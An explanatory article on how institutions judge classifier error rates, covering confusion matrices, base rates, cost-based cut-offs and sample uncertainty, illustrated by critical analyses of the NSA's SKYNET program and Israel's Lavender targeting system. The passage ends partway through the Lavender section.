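# How institutions decide that an AI system's error rate is acceptable enough to deploy

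## Error rates, base rates and the cost of mistakes

A classifier is a system that sorts cases into categories, usually by giving each case a score. Armies use classifiers to pick out people to watch or attack, welfare agencies to choose which claims to investigate, and hospitals to find patients who may have a disease. Most modern classifiers are built with machine learning, in which a program learns from past cases which features go with which category and then applies those patterns to new cases. Every classifier gets some cases wrong, so before an institution deploys one, someone has to decide, openly or by default, how many mistakes are acceptable. The highest error rate that an institution will accept is its tolerance.

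A classifier has several error rates, and improving one usually worsens another. Each is measured on a sample that may not resemble the people the institution plans to use it on. Comparing one measured error rate with a tolerance is therefore not enough to decide whether to deploy the classifier.

### Four outcomes and their rates

Suppose a welfare agency has 10,000 benefit claims, of which 200 are fraudulent. A classifier gives each claim a score from 0 to 100, and a higher score means that the claim looks more like past frauds. The agency picks a cut-off of 50 and investigates every claim that scores above it. Those claims are "flagged". Each claim then ends up in one of four cells, in a table that statisticians call a confusion matrix:

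| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 180 true positives | 20 false negatives | 200 |
| Honest | 490 false positives | 9,310 true negatives | 9,800 |
| Total | 670 | 9,330 | 10,000 |

A false positive is a case that the system flagged and should have left alone. A false negative is a case that it should have flagged and missed. Four rates follow from the counts:

- Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the system flags: 180 out of 200, or 90%. Machine-learning papers call it recall.
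- Specificity is the share of non-cases that it leaves unflagged: 9,310 out of 9,800, or 95%.
- The false positive rate is one minus the specificity: 490 out of 9,800, or 5%.
- Precision is the share of flagged cases that are true cases: 180 out of 670, or 27%. Medicine calls it positive predictive value.

The rates have different denominators. Sensitivity and specificity group cases by their true status, which nobody knows when the score comes in. Precision is calculated from the flagged cases, and the flag is all the investigator has. For that reason, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, consider precision more relevant for a clinician. Our agency could truthfully announce either that its system wrongly flags only 5% of honest claimants or that 73% of the people it investigates are honest. Anyone told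 that a system has "a 5% error rate" therefore needs to know which group of cases the percentage refers to.

Overall accuracy, the share of cases that the system gets right, is less useful than it sounds. Here it is 94.9%, but a system that flagged nobody would score 98%, because 98% of the claims are honest. Accuracy also counts a missed fraud and a wrongful investigation as equally bad. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (Flores, Smith and colleagues, 2025) makes the same objection to its use in medicine, where the two kinds of error seldom do equal harm.

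All of these counts depend on knowing which claims really are fraudulent. The judgement or test that people treat as the right answer is the reference standard, and often it is just another opinion. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (Anglin, 2026) points out that experts disagree with one another and make mistakes, so some evaluators prefer to report agreement between human and machine without deciding which was right. An agency also cannot fill in the "not flagged" column unless it investigates some of the claims the classifier did not flag. If it opens only the 670 flagged files, it can calculate the classifier's precision but will not find the 20 frauds the classifier missed.

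### The base rate

The base rate is the share of true cases in the population, which is 2% in the example. Suppose an agency where 20% of claims are fraudulent uses the same classifier, with the same sensitivity and specificity. Of 10,000 claims, 2,000 are fraudulent, and the system flags 1,800 of them. It also flags 5% of the 8,000 honest claims, or 400. Precision is now 1,800 out of 2,200, or 82%.

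The classifier is no better than before. There are simply more frauds for it to find and fewer honest people for it to trip over. In general, with b for the base rate:

precision = (sensitivity × b) / (sensitivity × b + (1 − specificity) × (1 − b))

The calculation is quicker with odds. A flag from this classifier multiplies the odds of fraud by sensitivity divided by the false positive rate, which is 90/5, or 18. At a base rate of 2%, the odds start at 2 to 98 and rise to 36 to 98, which is the same 27% probability as before. If only one claim in a thousand were fraudulent, precision would be just under 2%, with about 55 honest people flagged for every fraud caught.

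People tend to ignore the base rate when they read figures like "90% sensitive, 95% specific", and most guess a precision far above 27%. It is also easy to overlook that, when true cases are rare, precision depends much more on specificity than on sensitivity. If the first agency's classifier caught every fraud, precision would rise only from 27% to 29%. To reach 50% while still catching 180 frauds, the agency would have to cut its false positives from 490 to 180, which requires a specificity of about 98.2%.

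### Choosing the cut-off

The agency can change its error rates without touching the classifier, by moving the cut-off:

| Cut-off | Frauds flagged (of 200) | Honest claims flagged (of 9,800) | Sensitivity | Specificity | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 196 | 1,960 | 98% | 80% | 9% |
| 50 | 180 | 490 | 90% | 95% | 27% |
| 70 | 120 | 98 | 60% | 99% | 55% |

Lowering the cut-off catches more frauds but also flags more honest people. Engineers who compare scoring methods often plot sensitivity against the false positive rate at every cut-off, which gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. They then summarise the curve by the area under it, which is 1 for perfect separation and 0.5 for random guessing. But an institution runs its system at one cut-off, and *Machine Decisions and Human Consequences* (2018) notes that somebody must set it before deployment. The area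 under the curve doesn't show where to set it. According to Van Calster and colleagues, there is also no threshold for the area above which a model can be called useful.

What does give guidance is the cost of each mistake. Write C_FP for the cost of a false positive and C_FN for the cost of a false negative, each counted as the extra harm compared with having decided that case correctly. Let p be the probability that a particular case is a true one. If the agency flags it, the agency is wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP. If the agency leaves it alone, the expected cost is p × C_FN. Flagging is the cheaper choice when

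(1 − p) × C_FP < p × C_FN

which rearranges to

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If both mistakes are equally bad, the right-hand side is one half, and the agency should flag any case that is more likely than not to be fraud. If a missed fraud is nine times as bad as a wrongful investigation, the right-hand side is 1/10. If a missed fraud is a hundred times as bad, it is 1/101, a little under 1%.

The three cut-offs in the table fit these three cost ratios, for agencies with the same classifier and the same claimants. Among claims that score above 70, 55% are fraudulent. Between 50 and 70, 60 of 452 claims (13%) are fraudulent, and between 30 and 50, only 16 of 1,486 (about 1.1%) are. An agency that counts both mistakes as equal should therefore set its cut-off at 70, since the fraud rate in the next band down is well below one half. An agency with a ratio of nine to one should set it at 50. An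 agency with a ratio of a hundred to one should set it at 30 and investigate 2,156 people to catch 196.

The costs need not be money. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001), the standard statement of the rule in machine learning, allows for wasted time and the severity of an illness. Elkan also stresses that it can be right to act as if something were true when it is probably false, which many people find odd. For example, a bank may sensibly refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate. In his illustration, refusing a legitimate payment costs the bank $20 in annoyance, refusing a fraudulent one gains it $20, approving a legitimate one earns 2% of the amount, and approving a fraudulent one loses all of it. With those figures, the bank should refuse a $1,000 payment once the probability of fraud passes about 4%, but a $10 payment only above about 40%. So even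 one institution may have no single correct cut-off.

In medicine, the rule is commonly read as an exchange rate. Van Calster and colleagues give the example of choosing between extensive and conservative surgery for a woman with an ovarian tumour. A common recommendation is to operate extensively once the probability of cancer reaches 10%, which means accepting up to nine unnecessary extensive operations for each one on a woman who has cancer. When clinicians from different countries discussed the figure, their answers ranged from 5% to 40%, or from nineteen unnecessary operations per cancer to three for every two cancers. The exchange rate applies to the least likely case that still gets flagged. Precision is an average over everyone flagged, so it is normally higher than the cut-off probability.

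The rule can also be used to infer relative costs from a threshold. Anyone who flags only cases above a 90% probability is treating a false positive as nine times as bad as a false negative, even if nobody at the institution has said so. If either cost is missing, the rule can't produce a decision. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) includes test questions with a missing cost. In one, a model must decide whether to intervene with a student who may drop out, and is given the cost of a missed dropout but not of a needless intervention. The only correct response is to report the probability, point out the missing cost and decline to decide.

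The rule works on probabilities, and a score is not automatically a probability. It has to be calibrated, meaning that of all the cases which receive a score of 10%, about 10% are true cases. Calibration is not sufficient for a useful system, since a classifier that gave every claim the base rate of 2% would be perfectly calibrated and would help nobody. Nor does it have to hold everywhere. As Flores and colleagues show, a score that is right around the cut-off supports the right decisions even if it is badly off elsewhere. (Calibration also conflicts with other measures of fairness, which is one reason why a classifier's error measures cannot all be equal across groups.)

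Institutions often set a minimum, such as "at least 90% sensitivity", without weighing the harms of different errors. Van Calster and colleagues object that this only seems reasonable, because the same 90% can require very different cut-offs depending on the specificity and the base rate, and so lead to very different treatment of people who are wrongly flagged. The objection is sound as decision theory, but a fixed minimum is useful in practice because a trial can clearly show that a system falls short of it.

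### What a sample can show

So far the agency has known the truth about all 10,000 claims. In practice it has a validation sample, the cases on which it checks the classifier's outputs against the reference standard. Say it draws 1,000 claims at random and investigates every one. It can expect about 20 frauds. Suppose the classifier flagged 18 of them, along with 49 of the 980 honest claims. The rates come out as before, at 90% and 95%, but another draw of 1,000 would have given somewhat different counts. The usual way to express this is an approximate 95% interval, a range whose method captures the true rate in about 95 of 100 repeated samples:

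p ± 1.96√(p(1−p)/n)

Here p is the observed rate and n is the number of cases used to calculate it. For specificity, n is 980 and the interval is quite narrow, from 93.6% to 96.4%.

For sensitivity, n is 20 rather than 1,000, because only the true cases count. The formula then gives 77% to 103%, but sensitivity cannot exceed 100%. The approximation breaks down when samples are small or when rates are close to 0 or 1, as the rates of good classifiers tend to be. A common fix is the Wilson interval, which in effect adds about two imaginary successes and two imaginary failures before computing the range. For 18 out of 20, it gives 70% to 97%. In Anglin's own example, with 300 true cases and a sensitivity of 88%, the two methods differ by only about half a percentage point. With 30 true cases, the simple formula gives 76.3% to 99.6% and the Wilson interval gives 71.9% to 95.5%. *Don't Use the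 CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against the simple formula below a few hundred cases and recommends the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one.

When fraud is rare, measuring a classifier's sensitivity takes a large random sample. To measure it to within three percentage points either way, the agency needs about 384 true cases, which at a base rate of 2% means investigating some 19,000 randomly chosen claims. The agency could instead build the sample from known frauds and known honest claims, say 400 of each. This can give a good estimate of sensitivity and specificity, provided that the known frauds resemble the unknown ones. But the precision measured in this sample doesn't carry over to actual use, because the agency has set the base rate to 50%. The same classifier would show a precision of 95% in the sample and 27% in use.

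If the sample contains no errors, the simple formula fails. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026), a paper on testing AI agents, points out that the interval shrinks to zero width, as if the true error rate were certain to be zero. A better method starts from the chance of n correct results in a row, which is (1 − p)ⁿ if the true error rate is p. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n. So no errors in 100 cases is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%, and no errors in 1,000 with up to about 0.3%. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule, for samples of more than 30, to surgeons reporting series of keyhole operations without a complication. In an example from Kaur's *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026), a system that fails once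 in a thousand cases would still show no failures in a 520-case test 59% of the time.

Both the interval and the 3/n rule require a random sample from the population where the classifier will be used, and neither corrects for a sample chosen another way. If failures are concentrated among people the sample barely includes, finding no errors in it puts no limit on the error rate in use, and a larger sample of the same sort does not help. The cases must also be independent. Suppose the agency's 1,000 claims came from 100 local offices, ten from each, and that claims from the same office are slightly similar, with a correlation of 0.1. The standard correction divides the sample size by 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.1, or 1.9. The agency then has the equivalent of about 526 independent claims, and its intervals should be correspondingly wider.

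Test samples can also be misleading in ways that are easy to miss. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, describe skin-cancer data that use biopsy results as the reference standard. Doctors order a biopsy only when a mole already looks suspicious, so the data leave out the unremarkable moles that make up most of what a clinic sees. They also warn that when developers reuse the same test set after each round of changes, information about the test cases leaks into the design, and measured performance rises above what the system would achieve on new patients.

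### How much evidence is enough

Suppose the agency would tolerate a false positive rate of up to 6%. Its sample gave 5%, with an interval from 3.6% to 6.4%, so the estimate is within that limit but the upper end of the interval is not. The formulas don't determine whether that is good enough.

The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it must be depends on "how serious a mistake would be". In Rudner's examples, we want a very high degree of confidence before accepting that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient, but much less before accepting that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects, even when the statistics are the same. The customary 95% confidence level also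 reflects such a decision, since it means tolerating one mistake in twenty.

Some of Rudner's opponents replied that the scientist only reports how probable a hypothesis is and leaves the decision to others. Rudner answered that announcing "the probability is p" means accepting the hypothesis that the probability is p, so the scientist still makes a judgement, one step earlier. In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele writes that critics were right to fault Rudner's argument, but defends its conclusion on other grounds for scientists who advise governments, partly by appeal to the difference between private and public decisions. The dispute matters less for deployment than for science in general, because an institution can't stop at reporting a probability and has to decide whether to switch the system on.

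Institutions differ in which errors they are more willing to accept. *Gatekeeping* (2026), a paper on the history of cold fusion, quotes the philosopher Heather Douglas on two examples. Emergency rooms accept many false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack, while courts let some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent. The same reasoning applies to conclusions about what a machine can do. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) considers a research competition whose scores suggested that people's life outcomes are hard to predict. Wrongly concluding that prediction does not work might deprive people of better-targeted help, while wrongly concluding that it does might waste public money and harm the people the policy was meant to serve.

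Kaur uses the principle to calculate a sample size. An evaluator who thinks a system is equally likely to have a failure rate of 1% or 0.5%, and who considers a wrong approval a hundred times as bad as a needless delay, should want about 915 consecutive trials without a failure before approving it. If both rates were ten times smaller, the number would be about 9,200. An evaluator less worried about a wrong approval could stop testing the same system much earlier, given the same results.

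How serious the mistakes are determines both the cut-off, which governs what happens to each person, and how much evidence the institution should demand before it trusts its own error rates. An institution can set the cut-off carefully and still neglect entirely the question of how much evidence it needs.

### When the population shifts

Even a large random sample describes only the population it came from. A population shift is a difference between the cases used to test a classifier and the cases it classifies in use. Three kinds are worth distinguishing because they cause different problems. Castro and colleagues call them prevalence shift, population shift (in a narrower sense than here) and annotation shift.

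**The base rate changes.** Fraud becomes more common in a recession, or a disease in winter. The base rate in use can also differ from the one in testing because the developers tested on a sample with extra true cases. If fraudulent and honest claims each look the same as before, sensitivity and specificity stay the same but precision changes, as in the 2% and 20% examples. The scores also become inaccurate, but they are easy to correct when the new base rate is known. Under a formula Elkan proved, the corrected odds for a case are its original odds multiplied by the new base-rate odds and divided by the old ones. A claim with a 40% probability of fraud where the base rate is 20% has a probability of only about 5% where the base rate is 2%. With a cut-off of 10%, the agency with the 20% base rate should investigate the claim and the agency with the 2% base rate should not. *Development and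 evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026), on detecting early cancer of the gullet, lists recalibrating scores, setting the decision rule and assessing performance as the steps where this kind of shift needs the most attention.

**The people change.** Imagine that the classifier's specificity is 96% for employees and 86% for the self-employed, whose incomes fluctuate. In a test sample with nine honest employees for every honest self-employed person, the average is 95%. If the agency extends the system to a region where half the honest claimants are self-employed, specificity drops to 91%. False positives among 9,800 honest claimants rise from 490 to 882, although the classifier treats each person as before. A well-fitted model does carry over to a new population if the link between a person's features and the right answer stays the same and the developers' data covered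 the full variety of people. Castro and colleagues say there are no guarantees for types of people missing from the data.

**The meaning of the label changes.** A new regulation may count late reporting as fraud, or the agency may replace its senior investigators with trainees who judge the same file differently. The claims look the same, but the correct labels have changed, so the old error rates no longer measure how well the system identifies what now counts as fraud. Castro and colleagues see no clear statistical fix. Someone may have to relabel cases under the new definition.

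These shifts can be hard for the institution using the system to tell apart. In the region with many self-employed claimants, the system flags 1,062 claims out of 10,000, up from 670. A manager who sees only that total could conclude that fraud has risen from 2% to 6.6%, because the original classifier would also flag 1,062 claims at that fraud rate. That would mean precision had risen to 56%, when it has actually fallen to 17%. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024) offers a method for separating a change in the base rate from a change in the images themselves, and reports that it works on chest X-rays, mammograms and photographs of the retina. Unlike such research data, cases in daily use arrive without the right answers, so someone has to find those answers for a fresh random sample that includes people the system did not flag.

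## Base rates and the NSA's search for couriers

SKYNET was a US National Security Agency (NSA) program that scored mobile phones in Pakistan by how closely their users behaved like al-Qaeda couriers. The Intercept (2015) published two slide presentations about it from the NSA documents that Edward Snowden leaked to journalists. The more detailed one, *SKYNET: Courier Detection via Machine Learning* (June 2012), reports a false positive rate of 0.008%, or one wrongly flagged phone in 12,500. Although that rate would be excellent for most uses of a classifier, the NSA was searching about 55 million phones for what may have been a few hundred people.

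### The experiment

The NSA had a few phones that it attributed to couriers for al-Qaeda's senior leaders, and it wanted to find others that "behave similarly". Its analysts worked from metadata, which shows where a phone is and when it makes or receives calls, but not what anyone says. The 55 million phones were all those seen in Pakistan that had not left Pakistan or Afghanistan. For each phone, the analysts computed 80 features, such as the number of different cell towers it used and its average number of incoming calls per day. They deliberately ignored whether a phone had been in contact with a known suspect.

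The NSA tested the classifier on seven known couriers or, strictly, seven pairings of a phone number with a SIM card. It set one pairing aside, trained the classifier on the other six, checked how the missing one scored, and repeated this for each of the seven. For comparison, it drew 100,000 random Pakistani phones and assumed that none belonged to a courier. That assumption introduces little error, because even if Pakistan had 1,000 couriers, the sample would include only about two.

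The analysts' first method scored each phone by its distance from the couriers' average behaviour. In early trials, at the cut-off where the miss rate equalled the false positive rate, both were between 10% and 20%. The method did "much worse" when the analysts compared the same couriers only with phones that had stayed in Pakistan and Afghanistan and did not belong to the US or its closest intelligence allies. To catch half the couriers, it had to flag 20% of those phones in one version and 43% in another.

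A random forest, a method that combines the votes of many decision trees, did far better. It caught half the couriers with a false positive rate of 0.18%. The analysts then added training examples by searching intelligence reports for the word "courier" and keeping the mobile numbers that had "interesting" travel patterns. With those examples, the model still caught half the couriers, and the false positive rate fell to 0.008%. One slide's title states that false alarms are very rare "if we're allowed to miss half of them".

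### The rates multiplied out

A search of 55 million phones wrongly flags about 99,000 at a false positive rate of 0.18%, and about 4,400 at a rate of 0.008%. How bad that is depends on how many couriers there were to find. The analysts gave no estimate, so the numbers in the first column below are assumptions.

| Couriers in Pakistan (assumed) | Couriers flagged | Precision at 0.18% | Precision at 0.008% |
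|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 0.05% | 1.1% |
| 1,000 | 500 | 0.5% | 10% |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 4.8% | 53% |

If Pakistan had 100 couriers, the better classifier would flag 88 innocent phones for each courier's phone it flagged, and the worse one nearly 2,000. For half of the flagged phones to belong to couriers, Pakistan would have needed about 8,800 couriers with the better classifier and 198,000 with the worse one. Even 1,000 seems a generous estimate for couriers serving one organisation's leadership, so probably at most 10% of the flagged phones belonged to couriers, and quite possibly around 1%.

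The classifier is still much stronger than the imaginary benefit agency's. By the odds version of the precision formula, a flag at the 0.008% rate multiplies the odds that a phone is a courier's by 6,250, compared with 18 for the agency's classifier. But the odds before a flag are only one in tens or hundreds of thousands.

People had made this objection to terrorist-hunting software well before 2012. In *Data Mining for Terrorists Doesn't Work*, the security specialist Schneier (2008) described a test that misclassifies 1% of terrorists and 1% of innocent people. If police use it on the 1,000 contacts of a known terrorist, one of whom is also a terrorist, it flags that person and about ten innocent people, which is a good start for police work. But it flags 3 million innocent people when used to find 100 terrorists among 300 million Americans, or 30,000 for each terrorist. Schneier (2012)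 made the same point about an airport screening program in *Criminal Intent Prescreening and the Base Rate Fallacy*, published a month before the date on the NSA's slides.

The NSA also seems to have had something like the narrower search in mind. In the second presentation, which The Intercept (2015) published as *SKYNET: Applying Advanced Cloud-based Behavior Analytics*, the courier models are one tool among many. Its sample queries look for people who fit a travel profile and are also one or two contacts away from a known suspect. If one in 1,000 such people were a courier, someone flagged at the 0.008% rate would have an 86% chance of being one. That figure is too high because it assumes that a suspect's innocent contacts look no more like couriers than anyone else does, when they probably live in the same towns and travel the same roads.

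### What seven couriers can show

The calculations so far assume that the error rates are accurate. The sensitivity is the least reliable of them. Half of seven is not a whole number, so the 50% must be a reading from a curve, and the classifier found either three or four of the seven. For four out of seven, the Wilson interval runs from 25% to 84%.

The false positive rate was measured on 100,000 phones, but it also depends on the seven couriers, because the analysts set the cut-off where it caught half of them. A rate of 0.008% means that eight of the 100,000 phones scored above the cut-off. The Wilson interval for that rate is roughly 0.004% to 0.016%, or between 2,200 and 8,700 phones in the whole country. The interval assumes a fixed cut-off, although a different seven couriers would have moved the cut-off and changed the rate.

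The comparison seems unreliable because the analysts' two measures disagree. Besides the false positive rate, they reported the mean reciprocal rank, which is the average of one divided by each courier's rank and is higher when couriers rank nearer the top. The extra training examples cut the false positive rate by a factor of more than twenty, but the mean reciprocal rank got slightly worse, falling from 1/9.9 to 1/14. With so few couriers, a shift of a few places by one or two of them can determine which classifier looks better.

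A larger problem is that the seven were couriers whom the NSA had already identified, and the analysts noted that the phones from al-Qaeda's network mostly clustered together on the 80 features. So the test measured how well the classifier finds more couriers of a kind the NSA already knew. It gave no upper bound on the miss rate among couriers who travelled differently or left their phones at home. The data on biopsied moles that Castro and colleagues describe have the same flaw. And if any courier used two of the seven phones, setting one aside left a close copy in the training data.

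Seven cases are still enough to show that the method works better than chance. If the scores had been random, the probability of at least three of the seven landing in the top 0.18% would have been about one in 5 million. The experiment was therefore good evidence that couriers' phones behave unusually, though very poor evidence about how many couriers a nationwide search would miss.

### The top of the list

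When the analysts ran the classifier on all 55 million phones, they looked only at the highest scores, which amounts to a much stricter cut-off. They had no list of true couriers to check against, so they counted how many of the top phones were "tasked", meaning already under NSA surveillance. Of the top 500 phones, 21 were tasked, compared with 0.64 expected by chance, and of the top 100, six were tasked, compared with 0.13 expected by chance. The analysts took this as a sign that they were "on the right track" and hoped it meant the detector would perform well "in the wild".

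This is a weak reference standard because it checks one NSA judgement against another, and the earlier judgement was not about couriers. According to The Intercept's report on the slides, the visible part of the list included supposed members of al-Qaeda and the Taliban, members of Pakistan's spy agency, and someone described only as "Sikh Extremist". The other 479 phones could have belonged to undiscovered couriers or to people who travel for a living. The analysts said that many untasked phones had interesting travel patterns, but reported no attempt to identify their owners.

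They did name Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad. His phone scored highest among those that had travelled to both Peshawar and Lahore, though not necessarily the highest overall. The slide labels him a member of al-Qaeda and the Muslim Brotherhood, and gives his number on a terrorist watch list and his employer, Al Jazeera. Zaidan "absolutely" denied belonging to either group. He had interviewed bin Laden several times and received taped messages from him, and his work took him to places and people that a courier would also visit. The classifier was arguably right about his movements, but it had no feature that could distinguish a journalist from a courier.

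The analysts presented Zaidan as an example of what SKYNET could do. The watch-list number suggests that the government had suspected him before the classifier scored him, so his high score would have looked like confirmation. If that suspicion was wrong, the check against existing records counted a false positive as a success. The NSA declined to explain the label.

### The argument over drone strikes

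SKYNET drew much more attention in February 2016, when the technology site Ars Technica published a critique suggesting that the NSA might be using it to choose drone targets. Nextgov's *Did NSA’s Terrorist-Hunting SKYNET Computer Target Innocents?* (2016) repeated the critique's main points, including the figure of 99,000 mislabelled people. The critique relied on Patrick Ball, a statistician and director of research at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group. Ball objected that the program had very few known terrorists to learn from. He added that if the NSA had trained and tested it on the same records, "their assessment of the fit is completely bullshit".

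Ball's first objection is right. The second applies only if the analysts tested the forest on its training data, and they didn't do that for the couriers, because they held out each pair before testing on it. Popular Science's *Can The NSA’s Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* also described a test in which the NSA trained on six of the seven. The slides are less clear about the 100,000 random phones. If the analysts trained and tested on the same phones, the forest could partly have memorised them as innocent, and the true false positive rate would be higher than 0.008%.

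The charge about drones is harder to settle. Michael Hayden, a former NSA director, said in 2014 that "we kill people based on metadata", and the US carried out hundreds of strikes in Pakistan, but no public document shows that a SKYNET score by itself led to one. In *The Guardian*, Martin Robbins questioned whether and how the program's output had influenced targeting. According to Just Security's *How Should International Law Deal With Doubt in the Era of Drones*, SKYNET probably did not pick targets alone, and metadata was more likely one source among several. One slide in the second presentation calls for a "human in the loop" to evaluate and prioritise the travel reports. Zaidan later sued the US government, believing that SKYNET had put him on a list of people to kill. A federal judge dismissed his claim after a hearing in 2018, calling the connection between SKYNET's list and the kill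 list speculation.

The lack of evidence is only mildly reassuring, since the NSA refused to answer questions about how it used the results. Just Security also pointed out that belonging to a suspect network does not by itself make someone a lawful target. Even a correct flag would therefore not have settled whether a strike was lawful.

The precision the NSA needed depends on what it did with the phones it flagged. If an analyst spent ten minutes on each of the top 500, a precision of 1% might have been well worth the trouble to the NSA. The same precision would be indefensible as grounds for killing someone. The analysts gave no acceptable error rate for either use and named no official who had approved one. They wrote that much remained to be done.

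### Why a small rate misleads people

The NSA's analysts at least compared their results with chance. But an official who hears only "a false alarm rate of 0.008%" may well conclude that a flagged person is almost certainly a courier. Psychologists call this mistake base-rate neglect, and doctors are prone to it too.

In the classic demonstration, Casscells and colleagues (1978) asked 60 students and doctors at Harvard Medical School a question. If a disease affects one person in 1,000 and the test for it has a false positive rate of 5%, what is the chance that a person with a positive result has the disease? The answer is about 2%, assuming the test detects every case, which the question didn't state. Eleven of the 60 got it right, while 27 gave the most common answer, 95%. *Comprehension and computation in Bayesian problem solving*, a review of the field, still uses the study as a point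 of reference.

Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1995), in *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction*, argued that people get these problems wrong largely because the numbers are given as percentages. In their main example, 1% of women have breast cancer, a mammogram detects 80% of cancers, and 9.6% of healthy women also test positive. The chance of cancer after a positive result is 7.8%, but they cite an earlier report in which 95 of 100 physicians put it at 70% to 80%. Stated as counts, 10 of 1,000 women have cancer, and 8 of those 10 test positive, along with 95 of the 990 healthy women. So 8 of the 103 women who test positive have cancer, which is clear without the precision formula because the counts already include the base rate. Given problems in this form, people with no statistical training reached the right answer by the right reasoning up to half the time.

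Using counts instead of percentages also helped physicians. *Illusion of knowledge in statistics among clinicians* reports that physicians who saw percentages were right in 10% of cases, and Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1999) report 46% for those who saw counts.

Later work found the same effect but lower scores. *When, Why, and for Whom Are Natural Frequency Formats Most Effective?* (McDowell and Jacobs, 2016) pooled 90 effects from 30 papers and confirmed that counts help, though less when both versions of a problem come with a diagram. In the full meta-analysis a year later, 4% of answers were correct with probabilities and 24% with counts. *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies* (Weber, Binder and Krauss, 2018) examined why three-quarters of people still fail and found that many turn the counts back into probabilities before they start. *Numeracy, frequency,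 and Bayesian reasoning* (Chapman and Liu, 2009) found among 342 college students that counts mainly helped those who were already good with numbers. Odds are quicker on paper but do not seem to solve the problem. In *Risk expression using likelihood ratios and natural frequencies in Bayesian inference tasks*, a 2025 trial with medical and psychology students, 36% of answers were correct with counts and 22% with odds.

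Counts also have to come from the right population. Counts taken straight from the NSA's test would suggest that about 30% of flags were correct, since three or four couriers and eight other phones scored above the cut-off. But the test compared the seven couriers the analysts knew about with 100,000 other phones. At that ratio, Pakistan would have about 3,850 couriers.

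## Israel's Lavender targeting system and its validation sample

The Israeli army used a program called Lavender in Gaza to pick out suspected militants. *‘Lavender’*, an article by Yuval Abraham published in the Israeli-Palestinian +972 Magazine in April 2024, reports that intelligence staff checked several hundred of the people the program had flagged and judged 90% of the flags correct. According to the article, the army then let officers act on Lavender's flags without examining the evidence behind them. The army denies using the program in this way.

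### The reported approval

Lavender processed surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. It rated nearly everyone from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be active in the military wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group. Like SKYNET, it learned from known members and scored other people by how closely they resembled those members. The features it used are not public, but Abraham describes a book in which the commander of Unit 8200, the army's signals intelligence unit, proposed a similar machine. The book's examples of incriminating features include changing phones every few months, changing addresses often and being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant.

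In earlier wars, the Israeli army bombed people in their homes only if they were senior commanders, and officers built the case against each one by hand. After the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, it decided to treat every member of Hamas's military wing as a target, whatever their rank. This expanded the target list from a few dozen people to tens of thousands, including junior members whom Israel had not routinely tracked before the war. Lavender supplied the names, listing some 37,000 at its peak.

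Officers at first used Lavender only as an aid. About two weeks into the war, Abraham's sources said, staff drew a random sample of its targets and found that it was 90% accurate in identifying "affiliation with Hamas". The army then authorised sweeping use, and from then on more or less expected officers to treat Lavender's flags as orders. The Guardian's *‘The machine did it coldly’* (2024), which draws on the same six intelligence officers, adds that Unit 8200, which had developed Lavender and adjusted its algorithm in the first weeks of the war, then did the sampling itself.

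Neither article names the official who gave the approval or reports a minimum accuracy that the army had set in advance. If the army had set no minimum, 90% became its standard only because that was the measured result.

### Two ways to state the result

If 90% of the 37,000 flags were correct, Lavender listed 3,700 people by mistake. The sample size is given only as "several hundred," so the uncertainty around that number can't be calculated exactly. If the staff checked 300 people and found 30 errors, the usual 95% interval for the error rate runs from 6.6% to 13.4%, or from about 2,400 to 5,000 people. With 900 checks and 90 errors, it runs from about 3,000 to 4,400 people. Even 300 checks are enough to rule out an error rate of 1% or 30% among the people on the list that day, so the sample's size was not its main weakness.

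The same 3,700 mistakes amount to a false positive rate of 0.16% among the roughly 2.3 million people in Gaza who were not militants. Lavender therefore wrongly flagged about one civilian in 600, even though one in ten people on its list should not have been there. The 0.16% rate is low partly because roughly three-quarters of Gaza's residents are women or children, who were easy to rule out because the army mostly did not expect them to be fighters. Among adult men alone, the false positive rate would be about 0.7%.

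By this measure Lavender was much worse than the NSA's SKYNET classifier, whose false positive rate of 0.008% was a twentieth of Lavender's. Yet Lavender's precision was apparently 90%, while SKYNET's was probably 10% at most. The difference comes from the base rate. If 33,300 of Lavender's flags were correct, at least 1.4% of Gaza's residents were militants. In Pakistan, even by a generous guess, only one phone in 55,000 belonged to a courier.

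The Israeli staff sampled from the flagged people, so they measured precision directly. This was a better design than the NSA's for deciding what to do about people on a list.

Pre-war estimates offer a rough check on the 90% figure. According to The Guardian, the US and Israel put Hamas's military wing at 25,000 to 30,000 people. If all 37,000 people Lavender listed had been marked as Hamas fighters, at most 30,000 of them, or 81%, could have been correct. The list also covered Islamic Jihad, so the estimates don't refute the 90% figure. But they suggest that for it to be true, either Lavender found most members of both groups, or the staff counted as members some people the estimates left out.

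### From the sample to the strikes

Because the staff sampled only flagged people, they could not count the militants Lavender had missed, and they learned nothing about the people who scored just below the cut-off. The second gap mattered even if the army worried only about bombing the wrong people, because it later lowered the cut-off. A senior officer whom Abraham calls B. said that on days without enough targets "we attacked at a lower threshold", and that superiors shouted at his team to bring more. The figure of 37,000 was a peak, and he said the number "changed all the time" depending on where the army set the cut-off.

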